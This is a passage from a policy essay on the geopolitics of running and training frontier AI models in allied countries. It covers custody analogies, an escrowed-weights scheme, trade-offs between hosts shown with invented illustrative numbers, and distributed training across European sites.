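The ground station at Pine Gap, near Alice Springs, opened in 1970 and serves American intelligence satellites. Americans and Australians run it together and work side by side in most of the station, though each country keeps its own communications room. Australian ministers say that the station operates with their "full knowledge and concurrence", meaning that they understand what it does and agree to it. This doesn't give Australia a veto over each use. In October 1973 the United States put its forces on nuclear alert and passed the order through another base in Australia without telling the Australian government first.

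Pine Gap has lasted partly because each side controls something the other needs. Australia has the land and the United States has the satellites. That balance would be missing if an American model ran in Alice Springs, because the weights would be on Australian land too. Joint staffing would still help, since an attack like TEE.fail requires time alone with a server, which the supplier's own guards could prevent.

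American nuclear weapons in Europe show how a supplier can keep custody of something on an ally's territory. The United States stores about 100 bombs at European air bases, where American troops guard them and, in several countries, allied pilots train to drop them. In 1960, visiting members of Congress found American bombs mounted on allied aircraft and guarded by a single American soldier. Two years later, the United States decided to fit the weapons with coded locks so that an ally who seized one couldn't easily set it off.

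A coded lock suits a bomb because the bomb stays locked unless there is a war, but a model has to be unlocked whenever anyone uses it. Even a supplier with good security depends on the host country. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkey cut outside power for about a week to Incirlik air base, where American bombs were reportedly stored.

Estonia keeps backups of important government databases in Luxembourg, in what it calls a data embassy. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part of the data centre without permission. An American supplier could ask for the same status for its servers in an allied country. This would address one concern in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), that a host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change its operations. It wouldn't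 protect the servers from physical attacks, such as the Iranian drone strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026.

### Would a second host help?

A model is harder to steal when fewer places hold it, but each of those places then has more power over everyone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the hosts are independent and each has a 5% chance of having the model stolen in a given year and a 10% chance of cutting off a particular partner.

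| Hosts able to run the model | Chance of a theft | Chance that the partner loses all access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 1% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |

Adding a second host lowers the cut-off risk by nine percentage points and raises the theft risk by just under five. Adding a third lowers the cut-off risk by less than one point and raises the theft risk by almost as much as the second did. On these figures, it would be sensible to stop at two hosts.

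Setting up an independent second host is much harder than opening a second site. A site in Canada wouldn't help if an American company ran it, because one letter from the Commerce Department could stop both sites. The second host would need its own legal right to run the model and enough spare chips to take on the other's users. An American supplier would therefore have to give Canada the weights. Middle powers that trained their own model could set up two hosts more easily, and they would also need a second host. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a partnership would guarantee its members access to its models, but that guarantee would depend on France if every model ran there.

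An escrowed copy is a cheaper substitute. The partners would store an encrypted copy in an allied country, split the key into five shares, any three of which could unlock it, and agree to open the copy if a cut-off lasted more than, say, 30 days. A split key suits an escrowed copy because the copy isn't in use. The supplier could hold one share, but if it held three it could block the release. Someone would also have to replace the copy with each new model, check on protected hardware that it worked, and keep enough chips ready to run it. Once the partners opened the copy, the key split would no longer protect it, so a supplier would agree only if it trusted them to protect the weights during a serious quarrel.

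Exit rights offer less protection. A partner could negotiate a notice period, a refund and continued use of an older model, much as a treaty might provide for members that leave a joint project. But the supplier would have to honour those promises in the middle of a dispute. Bostrom suggests that governments with data centres on their territory could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke the agreement. Seized machines wouldn't run a properly encrypted model, though the chips would be valuable. Brookings warns that host countries could use this leverage against the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving the data centres would be very expensive. The threat of seizure might deter a supplier from building data centres in an allied country as well as from cutting that country off.

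### Training in several countries at once

Two sites may be enough to run a model, but training one could take more sites. According to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), Europe had computing power equivalent to about 123,000 H100 chips at the beginning of 2026, but each of its clusters was too small for frontier training. The paper concludes that distributed training could combine these clusters, though it can't make up for Europe's shortage of chips. Smaller sites are easier to supply with electricity, and more countries would benefit from hosting them.

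Each of those sites would also need protection, because each would normally train its own full copy of the model. If a training run needed 100,000 chips and each country could offer 20,000, five sites would hold the weights until the run ended.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. In those cases, though, a single company could set the security rules for the whole run. Cross-border projects are much smaller. EuroHPC JU's *Federated Training of a 32B-Parameter LLM Across Heterogeneous European HPCs* describes a plan to train a 32-billion-parameter model across supercomputers in different European countries. A one-trillion-parameter model would be about 30 times as large. Belfield prefers a single location partly for efficiency, and cites an experiment in which a small model took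 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the work was distributed. Newer methods need far less communication between sites, so the slowdown may now be smaller.

If five countries trained a model together, three could then erase their copies and leave the other two to run it. A half-trained model is worth less to a thief than a finished one, so the risk of theft would be greatest in the last weeks of training, when all five sites would need full protection. As with a member that leaves a project, nobody could prove that the three had erased every copy. Persuading them to do so might be even harder, because a country that had joined in order to have its own data centre would be giving up the copy that protected it from the other two.
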